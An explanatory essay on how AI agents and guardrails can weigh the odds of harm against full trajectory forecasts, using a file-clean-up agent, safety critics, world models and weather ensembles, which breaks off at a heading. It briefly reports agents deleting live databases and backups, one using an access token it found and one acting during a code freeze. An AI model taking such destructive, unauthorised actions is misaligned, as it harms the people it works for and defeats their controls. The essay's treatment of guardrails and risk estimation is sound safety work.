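# Estimating the odds of harm or forecasting the future: how AI systems can decide under uncertainty

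## The choice between forecasting events and estimating odds

Decision-making under uncertainty means choosing what to do without knowing for sure what will follow, as people do when they insure a house or agree to an operation. AI systems now do it too, because many of them run code, move files and send messages as well as answer questions. Before acting, such a system can forecast how events will unfold after the action, or it can estimate the odds that the action will end in a particular harm. An estimate of the odds is a probability, such as 1 in 500, with no account of how the harm would come about.

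A forecast of events contains more information than an estimate of the odds of one harm, and it usually takes more work. The estimate is a single number, which may be all that is needed for a decision about that harm. Whether it is enough depends on the decision, how the number was produced and how reliable it is.

### An agent that clears old files

Suppose a company's servers have filled up with old files, and an AI agent offers to clear them out one folder at a time. Each clean-up saves the company $200 in storage fees and staff time. Occasionally, a folder that looks abandoned holds a database the company still needs. If the agent deletes that database and no copy survives, the company loses $50,000 but still saves the $200, so it ends up $49,800 worse off. If the agent leaves the folder alone, the company neither gains nor loses.

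Before deleting a folder, the agent could ask what will happen if it does. A good answer would describe a sequence of events. For example, the deletion frees some disk space tonight. On the first of the month, the billing program tries to read a table that no longer exists and stops with an error. An engineer then checks the backups and finds either one from last week or none since spring.

The agent could also estimate how likely the company is to lose a database it needs. A good estimate is about 0.2%. It leaves out the billing program and the engineer, and it is directly relevant to the $50,000.

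Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction when testing AI agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They have models predict danger in two modes. In the "direct" mode, a model judges the risk at some later step without predicting what happens in between. In the "iterative" mode, it predicts each step in turn and uses the earlier predicted outcomes to judge the later risks.

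### Actions, trajectories and harm events

An action is anything the agent can do at a given moment, including doing nothing. The file agent can delete the folder, leave it, or ask an employee first. An outcome is how things stand afterwards, for example that the folder is gone and the company still has all the data it needs.

The agent rarely sees everything that the outcome depends on. Researchers usually model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state, and the agent observes only part of it. When the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes next. On the company's servers, the state includes whether any program still reads the folder, but the agent observes only file names, sizes and dates of last use.

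A trajectory is one complete sequence of events that follows an action. The story about the billing program is one trajectory, and the same story with a working backup at the end is another.

A harm event is a stated outcome that either happens or does not within a stated period. For the file agent, the event is that, within 90 days of the clean-up, the company has permanently lost a database it needs. A case at the hosting company Railway shows why the exact wording matters. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab recounts how a customer's AI agent found an access token on the customer's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held a live database. Railway's interface carried out the command at once, with no way to undo it, and the backups seemed to have vanished too. Railway later recovered all the data, so the event "the agent deletes a live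 database" happened but "the company permanently loses it" did not. Before the command ran, someone could have sensibly given very different odds for these two events.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions in each situation. "Delete any folder that no program has opened for a year" is a policy for the file agent. A timid policy would be to ask an employee about every folder. The policy affects the odds of harm even when the action stays the same. An agent that checks whether anything has broken after each deletion, and restores the files if so, will cause fewer permanent losses than one that goes straight on to the next folder and eventually deletes the backups too.

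### World models and rollouts

To forecast, an AI system needs something that can produce trajectories, such as a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Given the folder's listing and a delete command, the file agent's world model would predict the state of the server after the command runs, including any error messages.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. The team concedes that researchers have no agreed definition. The team's own definition covers only the physical world, which would exclude the company's servers. Researchers working on software agents use the term more loosely, and their world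 model is often a large language model that receives a proposed action and describes what it would lead to.

A rollout is one simulated trajectory, made by feeding a world model's predictions back into the model. For the file agent, the model might first predict that the deletion succeeds. Given that, it predicts that the nightly backup runs without the folder, and then that the billing program fails on the first of the month. From the second step on, the model works from its own predictions, without new observations of the server.

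### A best guess, a distribution and the probability of one event

In ordinary speech, "forecast" can mean several things, including the probability of one event, such as a 30% chance of rain, and a best guess at a course of events, such as a storm crossing the coast on Tuesday and weakening inland. These two meanings are easy to confuse, and the file agent example shows how much the difference matters.

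Suppose that everything that could follow from deleting one particular folder boils down to four courses of events, with these probabilities:

| What follows the deletion | Probability |
|---|---|
| No program needed the files, and nothing else happens | 95% |
| A weekly report fails, and an employee repairs it at negligible cost | 4% |
| A needed database disappears, and staff restore it from a backup at negligible cost | 0.8% |
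| A needed database disappears, and no usable copy exists | 0.2% |

A single best-guess forecast gives the most likely course of events, which here is that nothing else happens. It will be right 19 times out of 20, but it doesn't mention a database. A distribution over trajectories is the whole table, with every course of events and its probability. In practice there would be millions of courses, too many for anyone to write down. The probability of the harm event is a single number, 0.2%, and doesn't include the other rows.

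Now suppose the backup system becomes unreliable, so that the last two probabilities swap. The probability of a permanent loss rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, but the best guess stays the same. A system that acts only on its best guess would therefore treat the two folders alike, no matter how accurate the guess is.

The change does show up in the full table, and anyone who has the table can read the odds of permanent loss from it. But no one can work out the table from those odds alone, because countless different tables have 0.2% in the last row. Someone who knows only that number cannot tell whether the loss would come to light tomorrow or in two months, or which backup to check first. An employee planning a repair needs to know these things, but an agent that only has to decide whether to delete the folder may not.

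### What the numbers mean

A probability of 0.2% can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of many similar cases in which the event happens. If the company ran 10,000 clean-ups of folders like this one and 20 of them ended in a permanent loss, the frequency would be 0.2%. A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects the event in a particular case, given what they know. This folder either holds a needed database or it does not, and the agent's 0.2% reflects the little it can see from outside. A colleague who remembers that the billing team once used the folder should give a higher number, and the two estimates can differ without either being a mistake.

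*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in its design for an AI system that only predicts. The system should report what one can reasonably anticipate from all the available information, which is distinct from the true distribution behind the data, which nobody knows. An honest, well-reasoned belief can therefore still be inaccurate because the evidence was thin.

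Choosing an action requires knowing how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for whoever bears it. Dollars can serve as utilities if every dollar counts the same. The lost database costs 250 times what a clean-up brings in, and a large company might well weigh the two outcomes in exactly that ratio. A small company that could not pay its staff after a $50,000 loss would give the loss more weight.

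The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the chance of permanent loss is 0.2%, the expected value of the clean-up is the $200 benefit minus 0.2% of $50,000, or $100. With the unreliable backups, the chance rises to 0.8% and the expected value falls to minus $200. In both cases, the best guess is that nothing else happens.

### Why the question has become practical

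For most of the history of computing, a program did what its programmer had written, and the programmer could consider the consequences beforehand. AI agents, however, choose many of their own steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The file agent fits this definition if it can issue a delete command.

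Agents also take on longer jobs than they used to. The research organisation METR rates each agent by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. This figure measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

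When an agent takes many steps, harm can appear long after the action that caused it. Zhao and colleagues point out that an action can look safe when the agent takes it but change the environment in a way that leads to irreversible damage later. For example, the file agent might delete a folder of old backups on Monday, and the company would not notice until a disk failed on Thursday.

Most of what agents do is harmless. From a sample of nearly a million tool calls, mostly routine ones, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the data date from late 2025 and early 2026. But the exceptions can do serious damage. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to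 live systems. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a server migration in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a website's live infrastructure and its backups.

Having a person approve every step gets less practical as the steps multiply, and people stop reading the requests. Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many of them approve by reflex.

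Developers have therefore turned to guardrails, which are checks that let a proposed action through, block it or send it for review. On the company's servers, a guardrail would examine each delete command before it runs. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, is typical. It receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. If it finds the action unsafe or unrelated to the task, it blocks the action, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else.

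Guardrails of this sort are already in everyday use. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default checked each action with an automatic classifier meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox, based partly on the action's likely impact.

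A guardrail can judge an action's "likely impact" by estimating the odds of specific harms or by predicting what the action would lead to. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would estimate the odds, which Yoshua Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours is "sufficient" for preventing a bad action, whereas guardrails such as *SafePred* (2026) look ahead. The choice also affects the running cost, since the guardrail has to run before every action it checks. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a cheaper design, notes that looking ahead with a large language model can be expensive for each action. If checking a folder costs more than the $200 that clearing it brings in, the company would do better to keep the old files.

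## Computing the odds of harm with and without simulating futures

The odds of a harm are the combined probability of all the trajectories in which the harm happens. An AI system can estimate them by simulating many trajectories and counting the bad ones. It can also estimate them without simulating anything, by solving equations for the chance of eventual harm or by learning from records of how past cases ended.

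### Adding up the harmful trajectories

For an action *a* and a harm event *H*, the odds are

P(*H* given *a*) = the sum of P(*τ* given *a*) over every trajectory *τ* that contains *H*

Only one trajectory can happen, so the sum doesn't count anything twice. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the probability of reaching a failure state as a sum of this kind over all the trajectories an agent could take under its policy.

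Suppose the file agent takes on a riskier job than the folder described earlier and works through it in steps. At each step, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on whether the backups are running:

| Current situation | Finishes safely | Switches backups off | Returns to normal running | Loses data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.949 | 0.05 | – | 0.001 |
| Backups off | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |

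The job ends when the agent finishes safely or the company permanently loses the database. From normal running, the chance that the very next step loses data is 0.1%. But the loss can also come later, and these are the shortest trajectories that end in it:

- The agent loses the data at once: 0.001.
- It switches the backups off, then loses the data: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.
- It switches the backups off, returns to normal, then loses the data: 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.000015.
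- It switches the backups off, returns to normal, switches them off again, then loses the data: 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00015.

Longer trajectories add almost nothing, because every extra trip away from normal running and back multiplies the probability by 0.015. The total probability of harm is about 1.12%, eleven times the immediate odds of 0.1%. The job would earn the company $150 on average if the odds were 0.1%, but at 1.12% it loses about $358 on average.

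Different trajectories can produce the same total. A second agent could never touch the backups but have a 1.12% chance of losing the data at its first step, which would give it the same odds of harm as the first agent. If the company made the backups impossible to switch off, and the first agent finished its job in the cases where it would have switched them off, that agent's odds would fall to 0.1%, while the second agent's would stay at 1.12%.

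### Counting harmful rollouts

Real systems have too many trajectories to list, so a simulator draws a sample of them. Starting from the current state, it lets the policy choose an action, then samples the next state from the world model's probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the job ends or the 90 days are up, and scores the rollout 1 if it contains the harm and 0 if it does not. The average score over many rollouts is the estimated probability of harm.

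With 10,000 rollouts of the example, about 112 would end in a loss, give or take 10 or so by chance. Rarer harms require more rollouts for a usable count. About 102 of those losses would happen while the backups were off, so an engineer looking through the rollouts would quickly see what to fix.

All this assumes that the world model has the probabilities right, including those of the unusual branches. If it put the chance of switching off the backups at 1% instead of 5%, the estimate would settle near 0.3%, and more rollouts would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The problem can get worse when an agent uses the model to choose between many actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

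### Solving for eventual harm

The same 1.12% comes out of two short equations. Let *p* be the odds of eventually losing the data from normal running, and *q* the odds with the backups off. From normal running, the loss either comes at the next step, or the agent switches off the backups and then faces odds of *q*. The same reasoning applies with the backups off:

*p* = 0.001 + 0.05*q*

*q* = 0.2 + 0.3*p*

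Substituting for *q* gives *p* = 0.011 + 0.015*p*, so *p* = 0.011 / 0.985, or about 1.12%, and *q* is about 20.3%. The two equations cover infinitely many trajectories, including those in which the agent switches the backups off and on a hundred times.

A recursive rule that defines the odds of harm at one state in terms of the odds at the next is called a Bellman equation. *Assured RL* (2020) derives one for the probability of violating a constraint at any point in a trajectory. This probability equals the expected damage at the first transition plus the average probability of damage from the state that follows.

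When there are millions of states, a computer usually approaches the solution by repeated updating. Here it would set *p* and *q* to zero and then apply both equations repeatedly. The value of *p* would be 0.1% after the first pass, then 1.1%, 1.1015% and 1.1165%. Each pass accounts for one more step, so the fourth value is the probability of a loss within four steps.

This still requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers instead train a neural network called a safety critic to estimate the odds of eventual harm from recorded steps. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic on records that each contain a state, an action, the next state and whether a violation occurred. If a violation occurred, the training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's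 current estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there, slightly reduced for the delay. Each update moves the critic's estimate towards the target, and over many updates the estimates rise for the steps that led up to a violation.

The critic never has to predict the next state, because the records supply it. It can also combine information from separate logs. For example, an agent might switch off the backups and finish safely in one log, while another log starts with the backups already off and ends in a loss. The critic can learn from these that switching off the backups is dangerous, even if no single log includes both the switch-off and the loss.

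In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, a critic estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the risk is above a threshold, a separate "recovery" policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety. This method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a physical robot.

A critic's output is often not quite a probability. Discounting, the reduction for delay, lowers the score of later harms. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the example's 1.12% becomes 0.91%. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the score equals the true probability only without discounting. But without discounting, the equation may not have a unique solution. If the agent could wait in some state forever, the equation for that state would reduce to *p* = *p*, which any number satisfies. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman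 operator* (2024) gives this as a reason why safety critics are hard to learn. Some critics are designed to differ from the probability. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the chance of failure so that the agent errs on the side of caution. *EigenSafe* (2025) objects that critics with no tie to the actual probability can make an agent needlessly cautious.

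Critics also become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a critic for a robot arm that plugs in a USB connector. It caught 82% of the unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but 57% when there were distracting objects on the table and the cable was laid differently. Their critic also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction, and the recovery policy intervenes when there is little evidence as well as when the risk is high. Adding the evidence trigger reduced unsafe events during training from an average of 32 per session to 15.

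### Learning from recorded outcomes

A predictor can also skip the intermediate steps. The company would collect records of past clean-ups, each showing what the agent could see beforehand, what it did, and whether a needed database was permanently lost 90 days later. A model takes the first two as input and outputs a number *x* between 0 and 1. Training penalises it by the squared difference between *x* and the outcome, which is 1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

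This procedure produces a probability even though no record contains one. Suppose a fraction *p* of the folders that look alike end in a loss. The average penalty for answering *x* is then *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*². Its slope is 2(*x* − *p*), which is zero when *x* equals *p*, so the best answer is the true frequency.

Such a predictor has to wait for complete outcomes, whereas a critic can learn from each step. But the predictor learns from real events, while a critic learns partly from its own estimates, which may be wrong. The records can also mislead the predictor. If employees have always stopped the agent from deleting suspicious folders, the logs contain hardly any such deletions, and the predictor has little data for estimating the odds of harm when the agent proposes one.

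### How errors grow in a rollout

In every long simulation, each step starts from the previous prediction, so early mistakes carry forward. A direct predictor avoids this problem. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the resulting error for a system without randomness.

Let ε be the largest error the world model makes in predicting one step from the correct state. Let *L* be the system's sensitivity, meaning that two states a small distance apart can be at most *L* times that distance apart one step later. Suppose the rollout is off by *e* after some number of steps. At the next step, the model makes a fresh error of at most ε. It also started from the wrong place, and the system can stretch that earlier error to at most *L* × *e*. So

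new error ≤ ε + *L* × old error

The rollout begins with no error. After one step the limit is ε, after two it is ε(1 + *L*), and after three it is ε(1 + *L* + *L*²). After *K* steps,

error ≤ ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴷ⁻¹)

The result depends heavily on *L*. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a rollout of 50 steps, the limit is about 0.1 if *L* is 0.9, because old errors fade. If *L* is 1, the errors add up and the limit is 0.5. If *L* is 1.1, the limit is 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error.

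A model that predicts the state *K* steps ahead directly from the starting state and the planned actions makes only one error. Direct prediction has the better guarantee whenever the largest size of that error is smaller than the limit on the rollout's error. It may not be, because what happens over 100 steps can be much harder to learn than what happens over one, so Li and colleagues say direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty rather than eliminating it.

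The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors often grow more slowly. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested four kinds of world model on simple simulated physics. Errors grew exponentially with the length of the rollout in one kind and much less in the other three. In a task with a spinning object, the error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

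The size of a rollout's error is also an imperfect measure of how well it predicts harm. A rollout for the file agent could misjudge the free disk space by many gigabytes and still correctly predict that the database survives, while a tiny mistake about whether last night's backup ran could reverse the prediction.

### The Direct Prediction World Model

Li and colleagues built the Direct Prediction World Model to test how well direct prediction works. The model compresses the whole list of planned actions into a single set of numbers, combines this with the starting state, and outputs the end state in one go. They trained it on horizons of up to 100 steps and tested it on four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a humanoid, a hopper and a walker).

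They compared it with two alternatives. MoSim has some of the physics of moving bodies built in. It learns to predict one step, then repeats that prediction to reach later steps. The any-step dynamics model (ADM) can predict a chosen number of steps ahead, but it processes the actions one at a time, and its published version trains on horizons of at most three steps.

When a mostly expert controller moved the humanoid, the direct model's average squared error 100 steps ahead was 5.8, compared with 17.5 for MoSim and 49.5 for ADM. On the cheetah, the errors were 0.4, 11.0 and 25.6, and MoSim's rollout produced no usable result at 200 steps. With random actions, however, MoSim was far more accurate than the direct model one step ahead on the hopper, and it was still more accurate 200 steps ahead on the cheetah (0.32 against 0.51).

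Li and colleagues then retrained ADM on horizons of up to 100 steps and left its design alone. These are the errors on the humanoid, on a normalised scale that is not comparable with the figures above:

| Steps ahead | Direct model | ADM, trained on up to 3 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.139 | 0.345 |
| 16 | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.258 |
| 100 | 0.266 | 0.776 | 0.300 |
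| 200 | 0.323 | 0.888 | 0.348 |

Retraining closed more than nine-tenths of the gap at 100 steps but made predictions one step ahead worse. Most of the direct model's advantage therefore came from training on distant outcomes, and a model that works through the actions in order can gain nearly all of it. But the training horizon has to be long enough. When the researchers trained the direct model on at most 50 steps, its errors rose sharply beyond that point.

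None of these experiments measured the odds of a harm. The models predicted end states in simulators without randomness, and the researchers did not test whether better predictions led to better decisions. Predicting only the end state can also miss a harm, such as a robot hitting a wall on its way to the right place. Still, a model that predicts end states needs little change to estimate odds. When outcomes are random, a model trained on squared error learns the average outcome, and if a loss counts as 1 and no loss as 0, that average is the probability of a loss. The file company's predictor is a direct prediction model whose end state is a single yes or no.

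### Weather forecasts by simulation

Forecasters get good odds by simulating the atmosphere, even though small errors grow quickly in these rollouts, particularly along the storm tracks of the middle latitudes. They run an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ slightly from one another, and count how many produce the event. If a city has a heatwave on Tuesday in 17 of 51 simulations, the raw estimate of the heatwave's probability is one in three.

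The best-known ensemble comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) says the centre makes each simulation in its physics-based ensemble by running the equations with slightly altered starting conditions and physical parameters. The simulations stay close together where the atmosphere is stable and spread out where it is sensitive to small changes. The growth of small errors would ruin a single long forecast, but in an ensemble it helps to show how uncertain the forecast is.

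AI models now do the same job. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began regular use of AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS beats physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and ECMWF says it produces forecasts more than 10 times faster. It still relies on the physics-based system for its starting conditions. The current version, introduced on 12 May 2026, forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. Like other AI weather models, it uses each prediction as input for the next (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The forecasts differ because of random noise, which the network learns during training to shape into realistic uncertainty, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

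Good ensemble forecasts no longer need large computers. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained three small networks that move the forecast forward 12 hours at a time and randomly switch off some of their own connections at each step, so every run differs. A 51-member, 15-day forecast takes 69 seconds on one graphics processor. For 2022, the system scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and lead time. The comparison somewhat favors Sonny-ENS at short range, because it started from a reconstruction of the weather that isn't available when a real forecast is made.

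Cheon also scored the odds themselves, for extremes that occur about 5% of the time at a given place and time of year. The score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always giving odds of 5%. For unusually high temperatures, it was 0.70 one day ahead, 0.48 at five days and 0.24 at ten. Counting simulated futures gave useful odds more than a week ahead, though for events far more common than the loss of a database.

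The forecasts for England's record heat of 19 July 2022 show why the whole ensemble matters, not just its average. Five days ahead, the average of the simulations was 7.7°C above normal for England and northern France, but the actual figure was 9.35°C. The individual simulations ranged from 4.1°C to 12.1°C above normal, so the ensemble included heat as extreme as what occurred.

Cheon's results also fit the lesson from the retrained ADM. The last stage of training used rollouts of one to three days instead of single steps. Leaving it out made the forecasts 2.8% worse overall and raised the day-15 error in the average forecast of one pressure-related variable in the tropics by 146%.

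*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Google DeepMind's AI model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially forecast southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's newest experimental system produces 64 possible tracks for a storm, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Counting the tracks that pass near a town gives a rough estimate of the odds that the storm will hit it, and the same tracks can be used for other towns. An ensemble like this can answer questions that nobody had in mind when training the model, whereas a predictor trained on a single yes-or-no event would need new training for each new question.

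An ensemble can forecast each location well and still misrepresent how conditions at different locations vary together. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to forecast sea levels at eight stations on the US East Coast. Its forecasts beat random draws from past years at every station, but were worse than those draws at capturing how sea levels at the stations rise and fall together. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, more training data did not close the gap between these two kinds of skill, but the gap was much smaller for an ensemble built from the true equations.

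Many harms are combinations of this kind. The company loses its data for good only if the agent deletes a needed database and no backup works. Suppose a simulator correctly gives the deletion a 1% chance and the lack of a working backup a 20% chance. If the two are unrelated, the odds of permanent loss are 0.2%. If the same fault tends to cause both, the odds could be as high as 1%, and a simulator that treats them as unrelated could underestimate the odds by a factor of five.

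### A good model or enough recorded harms

Weather forecasters have good models because they can learn from decades of detailed records and check each day's forecast against the actual weather. A good model can be used to estimate the odds of a harm that has never happened, if it represents each step leading to that harm accurately. For example, a company that has never lost a database might know how often its AI agent switches off backups and how often disks fail, and could use those rates to estimate the odds of a loss.

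Safety critics and outcome predictors usually need examples of the harm itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected such examples by deliberately driving their simulated agents into the nearest obstacle. In one task, they gave the critic 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough, and performance dropped considerably with fewer than that. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores unsafe examples separately and keeps replaying them, because a critic trained mostly on safe behaviour can lose the ability to recognise failure.

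When the critic receives its training examples also matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent on a simulated map had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, the area around a school. With a critic trained beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations. When the critic had to learn while the agent was acting, the agent still committed 87% and 83% fewer violations than two rival methods, but it had to commit some for the critic to learn from.

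The file company can't afford to learn that way. At odds of 1.12%, collecting 100 real losses would take about 9,000 jobs and cost $5 million in lost databases. It could instead run the agent on copies of its servers and record what breaks. Those odds would be only as accurate as the copies, which, like a world model, would have to resemble the real servers in whatever causes the losses.

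## When the odds of harm are enough to decide

Suppose the file company has both a detailed simulator of its servers and a predictor that outputs only the chance of permanent loss. If both give a particular folder a 0.2% chance, the agent should make the same decision whichever one it uses, provided that it chooses in a certain way and the company cares only about certain things.

### The argument

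The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent ranks its actions by expected utility.
2. The utility of a trajectory depends only on the benefit it brings and on whether certain harm events happen in it.
3. So two forecasts that agree on the expected benefit and on the odds of those events lead to the same choice, however much else they disagree on.

To see why the conclusion follows, give each harm event *H* a fixed cost *c*. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a cost that arises with probability P(*H*) averages out at *c* × P(*H*). So, for an action *a*,

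expected utility = expected benefit − *c*₁ × P(*H*₁ given *a*) − *c*₂ × P(*H*₂ given *a*) − …

The formula includes nothing else about the trajectories. For the file agent, it reduces to $200 minus $50,000 times the odds of permanent loss. One forecaster might think that any loss would be discovered within a week, when the billing program fails, and another that it would be discovered only after two months, when a disk breaks. If both put the odds at 0.2%, both value the clean-up at $100.

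The harms can depend on one another, but the total damage must equal the sum of the damage from each. If losing one of two copies of a customer list does almost no damage but losing both is a disaster, the formula needs a separate term for losing both.

The forecasts don't have to agree exactly. At odds of 0.1% the clean-up is worth $150, and at 0.3% it is worth $50. Leaving the folder alone is worth nothing, so the agent should delete it in both cases. Some decision rules depend on more than the average payoff, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes. But when there is one possible harm with a fixed cost and the benefit is certain, the odds of harm determine the chance of every possible payoff, so these rules can use them too.

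The odds can be enough to decide, but that doesn't make them easier to obtain. In his work on statistical learning in the 1990s, the statistician Vladimir Vapnik gave the classic reason for estimating them directly. He advised people with limited data to solve the problem they have without first solving a more general one, because the data may be enough only for the narrower problem. For example, a program can learn to tell spam from ordinary email without learning to write either. Likewise, records of past clean-ups might be enough to estimate the odds of a loss but far too few to learn how every program on the servers behaves. The advice is less useful when the records contain no losses.

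### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to world models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They propose judging a model only by the calculations an agent will use it for.

Take a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a number, such as the money the company can expect from that point on. In one step of planning, the agent adds the immediate reward *r* to the value of the next state *s*′, reduced by a discount γ, and averages over what might happen:

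*T*(π, *v*, *s*) = average of *r* + γ*v*(*s*′), starting from state *s* and following π

This is the same kind of update that computed the odds of eventual harm in the backup example. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they always give the same result:

*T*₁(π, *v*, *s*) = *T*₂(π, *v*, *s*) for every π and *v* in those sets and every state *s*

For example, the true probabilities for the folder described at the start were 95% that nothing happens, 4% that a weekly report fails, 0.8% that staff restore a lost database and 0.2% that the database is lost permanently. Suppose a world model swaps the first two numbers and so gives a failed report a 95% probability. It is a very poor simulator, but if *v* is minus $50,000 for a permanent loss and zero for everything else, it and the true model both give an average of minus $100, so they are value equivalent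 for that function.

Suppose the company also wants to know how much time its staff will spend repairing reports, at three hours each. The true model gives an average of 0.12 hours per clean-up and the bad one gives 2.85, so the two are no longer equivalent. Each new question of this kind rules out more models. The table's four probabilities must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. Matching the odds of permanent loss leaves two free, matching the repair hours leaves one, and matching the answer to one more independent question would fix the whole table. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left.

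They also prove that training a model for accuracy can be a mistake when its size is limited. The model that best fits the observed transitions may get the values wrong, even though another model of the same size would get them exactly right.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker condition, under which two models have to agree only on the value of each policy, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 when a harm event happens, a policy's value is minus its odds of harm, apart from the discount. A properly value-equivalent model therefore gives the right odds of harm even if its other predictions are wrong.

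Many different models can meet this condition, even if it covers every policy. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of four rooms. A model that met the condition allowed many diagonal moves that were impossible in the real grid, but its errors balanced out and every policy had the correct value. The researchers prove that the best policy in any such model is also the best policy in the real environment. The proof requires the model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy, a rule that always picks the same action in the same state. If the model gives the wrong value for only the best policy, the agent may choose a worse one.

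### Harms that the odds can miss

The premise about utility is the easier one to dispute, because what people care about rarely fits a short list of events, each with a fixed amount of harm.

Harms vary in severity. Two folders might each have a 0.2% chance of a lost database, but one database holds test data that would cost $1,000 to rebuild, and the other holds customer records whose loss would cost $50,000. The expected losses are $2 and $100. The company can account for this difference without forecasting trajectories, either by treating small and large losses as separate events or by training its predictor on the amount lost instead of on whether a loss occurs.

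Harm can also build up over many actions. Suppose three folders each hold a copy of the same database. Deleting the first two copies loses no data, so an agent that judges each deletion separately may see nothing wrong until only one copy is left. Even if the agent stops there, a single disk failure could destroy the company's data. An estimate of the odds of harm therefore has to account for what the agent will do next. A safety critic does this, but it needs the number of remaining copies as input.

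A more serious problem is harm that nobody thought to list. A folder might contain no database but hold emails that a court has ordered the company to keep. The odds of losing a database are zero, but deleting the folder could still be very expensive. A lawyer reading a trajectory forecast might catch this if the forecast includes the emails. An agent that scores simulated trajectories against the same short list of harms, however, would miss it. Forecasting helps here only if the person or system reviewing the forecast can recognise a harm it wasn't told to look for.

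In terms of value equivalence, a harm that nobody listed is a function outside the chosen set, and a model trained only on that set may be badly wrong about it. The company could cover many harms at once by adding a broad event, such as an employee later objecting to the deletion. But its predictor would need examples of such objections, and the most surprising harms are likely to have the fewest examples.

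Goals can also change. If the database doubles in value, the old odds still apply, and the expected loss at 0.2% rises from $100 to $200. If the company starts to worry about staff time instead, the 0.2% doesn't help, but a good simulator could estimate the effect on staff time. A designer who knows roughly what the future goals will be can prepare for them. The planning system in *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026), built for simulated robots, takes the goal as an input. It learns from recorded movements how far each situation is from many possible goals, and can then plan for new goals without further training.

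### Losses that someone can stop

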